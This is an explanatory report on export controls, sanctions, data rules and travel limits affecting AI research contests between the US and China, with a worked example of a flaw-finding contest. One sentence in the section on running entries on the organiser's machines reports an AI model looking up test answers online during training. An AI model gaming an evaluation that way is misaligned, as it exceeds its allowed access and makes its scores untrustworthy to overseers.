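The Commerce Department's export rules don't apply to technology or software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. The main exceptions are some encryption software and computer files for making guns. eCFR's *Published*, the government's online text as of August 2026, lists public websites, open libraries and conferences that the interested public can attend as ways to publish. People may also send an unpublished draft, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, reviewers or organisers of an open conference, as long as they intend to publish it. This wording dates from 2016, so it was already in place when IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing in 2019.

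A separate exemption covers fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. It applies before publication and includes privately funded research, whereas Reagan's 1985 directive covered only federally funded work. But under the export regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a result loses the exemption once a researcher or company decides to keep it private. The rules therefore did not cover Jordan's code for Muon, but would have covered an identical optimizer that an American company kept secret, though it might not have needed a licence.

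A government agency that funds research can limit participation to American citizens, and the results still count as fundamental research once the researchers have met the agency's conditions and are free to publish. So an agency could hold a citizens-only contest and then let everyone read the results.

If someone in the United States shows or explains technology covered by export rules to a foreigner, the law treats this as an export to the country where the foreigner most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Someone who moved from China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule applies to source code but not to compiled programs. An organiser who gives non-public source code to a Chinese student in Atlanta needs a licence if sending it to China would need one.

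Most ordinary software can be exported to China without a licence, but exporters usually need one to send anything covered by US export rules to organisations on the Entity List. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended these limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in November it suspended the extension for a year. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues one year suspension of new affiliates rule* explained that the extension would return on 10 November 2026 unless the department prolonged the suspension. An organiser who plans to share non-public material with a Chinese company therefore has to check who owns the company and whether the suspension still applies.

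### Sanctions, personal data and prize money

Under the U.S. Code, presidents can't use emergency sanctions powers to stop trade in "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and photographs. The Treasury reads this exemption narrowly. One set of its sanctions rules, reproduced on FindLaw, exempts only material that is already complete at the time of the transaction. A related definition on FindLaw excludes export-controlled software that isn't public.

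An American may send a finished paper to a university on the US sanctions (SDN) list, but this permission doesn't cover reviewing that university's draft, because the review would be new material. NeurIPS therefore still refuses papers from listed universities. Contest organisers have the same problem when they provide technical support or written feedback, but sharing a published benchmark is probably safe.

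Personal data need more care because since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China and several other countries access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data, such as face scans. The rule also exempts informational materials, but eCFR's *Information or informational materials* limits them to expressive works and excludes "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive" data. A company that licenses a face dataset to a Chinese laboratory probably cannot rely on that exemption.

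Under federal prize law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, individuals can win cash only if they are citizens or permanent residents, and private organisations only if they are incorporated and mainly based in the United States. Each agency sets its own rules on who may enter. The statute doesn't restrict who may read the results, and the government takes no responsibility for whether entrants obey export law. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA paid each team through its main contact or organisation and let the team divide the money, so foreign members could still benefit.

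### New American limits on research ties

On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reported that 88 of the 130 institutions were Chinese, and that the additions included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Pentagon said it wanted to curb unauthorised technology transfer. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory. A listed institution's American partners can lose Pentagon research funding, but the list doesn't stop the institution's students from downloading public benchmarks.

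Some proposals in Congress go much further. In 2025 the House of Representatives added the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with institutions tied to China and other adversaries, but the final defence law left it out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban trade in AI technology with China and to stop American companies from doing AI research there. The Senate sent it to a committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. If a similar law had been in force in 2015, it would have ended Microsoft's AI research in Beijing, which produced the residual network.

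### China's controls on people and technology

In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long placed similar limits on senior staff of state companies and some scientists. In September Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the first. The reports describe a permission requirement rather than a complete ban, and it's unclear how many people it affects.

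Since 15 September 2026, a published regulation has also let officials bar citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. In Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), two other kinds of exit ban last six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Officials normally have to explain the ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it, but they can skip this if notice might affect national security.

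宋 and 管, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that the regulation creates no general duty to get approval before travelling (*841 号令深度解读*, 2026). The reported permits for AI staff therefore seem to rest on other powers or on instructions from officials. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre, thinks the regulation gives a clearer legal basis to measures that China was already using (*出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*, 2026). In March, officials had reportedly kept the head of the AI company Manus in the country while Meta was buying the company. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the categories "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

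Travel limits don't stop engineers from submitting papers or entering online contests, but they probably prevent some transfer of tacit knowledge that limits on documents would miss. They also keep Chinese engineers from learning abroad. The United States requires people with security clearances to report foreign travel, but it has no comparable permit system for AI researchers at private companies.

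China also plans to control more technology exports. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, with 14 banned from export and 26 restricted. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the ministries described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through an online interface.

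The draft also affects open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. American export law generally stops applying when a company publishes its software, but under the Chinese system a release can require registration. If Beijing later refused some registrations, foreigners could no longer count on downloading new Chinese models.

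### What each option does for an organiser

Organisers can restrict who takes part or what they hand out, and most combine the two.

| Option | What it blocks | What still gets through | Whom it wrongly excludes | Cost in outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility by nationality | Prizes, support and contact | Everything public | Foreign students with no link to their government | Fewer strong entrants to compare |
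| Eligibility by institution | The same, for chosen organisations | Everything public; staff who join through a partner | Junior staff and co-authors who do no sensitive work | Fewer strong entrants to compare |
| Identity checks | Sham accounts and false affiliations | Teams with a willing front person | People without the right documents | Little |
| Held-out test set | Questions and answers | Scores and the type of task | Nobody | Outsiders can't find faulty questions |
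| Running entries on the organiser's machines | The test, even while entrants' software is taking it | Scores and running times | Teams that can't hand over their software | Outsiders can't repeat the test |
| Gated data | Anonymous downloads | Copies from approved users; models trained on the data | Independent researchers | Fewer people can repeat results |
| Delayed or partial code release | Early access, or the most dangerous parts | Papers, talks and proof that the method works | Small defenders who need the code | Nobody outside can check the code until its release |
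| Invitation-only evaluation | Most materials and contact | Published findings; whatever guests pass on | Capable people without connections | High, because the public has to trust the evaluator |

A nationality rule is the least precise option. It would exclude a Chinese doctoral student at an American university but admit an American who wanted to share the results. Rules about institutions can target a military laboratory more precisely, but they also affect companies whose methods the organiser may want to see, as at ImageNet.

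Identity checks mainly protect a contest's fairness. In one federal prize contest, DrivenData has entrants certify under penalty of perjury that they are eligible. That threat deters people in the United States more than people in China. The AI Cyber Challenge also required teams to disclose their members, affiliations and sponsors, which would make it harder for a barred organisation to take part unnoticed.

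A held-out test protects its questions well if it is large. One can measure how much a score gives away in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. ImageNet's hidden test had 100,000 images in 1,000 categories, so its answers contained

100,000 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 1 million bits

An error rate on 100,000 images can take 100,001 values, so it reveals at most about 17 bits. Baidu's 200 submissions could have revealed at most about 3,300 bits, or a third of one per cent of the information in the answers. The scores could still have helped Baidu choose between versions of its model. A test with 100 yes-or-no questions is far less secure, because a team that sees its exact score could work out every answer in a few dozen submissions. Organisers of small tests therefore need strict limits on submissions.

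Organisers that run entries on their own machines, as NIST does, don't have to send test questions to anyone. This also avoids the export problem, because no foreigner sees the material. But entrants have to trust the organiser with their software, and some companies won't. The organiser should also cut the machines off from the internet, or an AI agent might look up the answers, as Alibaba's model did during training.

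With gated data, the organiser knows who received a copy, but any approved user can make more copies without the organiser knowing. Sharing gated data with foreigners can also fall under the export rules, because data that people may not pass on don't count as published. The same applies to invitation-only evaluations where testers promise secrecy. Such evaluations suit material like SecureBio's virology questions.

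### A contest in finding software flaws

Suppose an American university is planning a contest in which AI systems look for flaws in open-source programs. A federal agency provides $1 million in prizes. The organisers are worried about a team at a Chinese military university on the Entity List.

The organisers decide to admit individuals of any nationality who disclose their affiliations, but to bar governments and organisations on the SDN list or the Entity List. Barring organisations on the Entity List goes beyond the AI Cyber Challenge's rules, but it makes sense here because entrants will receive some non-public source code, which a listed university could usually receive only with a licence. The Commerce Department also controls exports of certain tools for breaking into computers, though it exempts exchanges needed to report and fix a flaw.

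A team barred from a contest can still read the rules and the scoring formula when it opens. The organisers can't hide these from the team without also hiding them from potential entrants. The team's own government could also copy the contest, as China did with DARPA's.

Over the next months, the organisers publish 30 flaws that developers have already repaired, with a program that checks whether a system has found them. The barred team can practise on these tasks and make more of the same design. It doesn't get the entrants' cloud credits, technical help or private source code. Losing the technical help probably matters more than losing the credits, because the team can use its own computers and an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

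The organisers could give the practice tasks only to registered teams, but a single leak would defeat this restriction. The restriction would also keep volunteers who maintain open-source software from using the tasks.

For the final, the organisers hide 80 new flaws in real programs and run each entrant's system once on machines without internet access. The barred team sees only the ranking and the share of flaws each system found. The organisers could still score the barred team's own system without offering money or help, as NIST does with foreign face-recognition software.

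China might stop the team from sending its system abroad. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), a draft export-control catalogue would restrict exports of technology for discovering security flaws and ban exports of technology for generating malicious code. If it takes effect, the team might need permission to export its system.

The entrants will probably also find flaws that nobody planted. The organisers tell the software's maintainers first and wait 90 days before publishing a description. This wait gives protection only until the maintainers release a repair, because open-source repairs are public. The barred team can then compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw and attack computers whose owners haven't installed the update.

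The hardest decision is when to release the winning systems. If the organisers wait three months, the barred team gets almost everything at that point except the entrants' experience. Some of those who want the systems will have found a substitute by then, so the delay costs them less than three months. With a delay of T years and a rate λ of finding substitutes, the average time without the capability because of the delay is

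(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

At the illustrative rates used for the withheld flaw-finding tool, 3 per year for a foreign intelligence service and 0.75 for small defenders, a three-month delay sets the service back about 2.1 months and the defenders about 2.7. If the organisers give the systems to maintainers of important open-source projects on the first day, those defenders lose no time and the service still has to wait. If they can't arrange that, they should publish the systems immediately, unless the service could do considerably more harm with them than the defenders could prevent.
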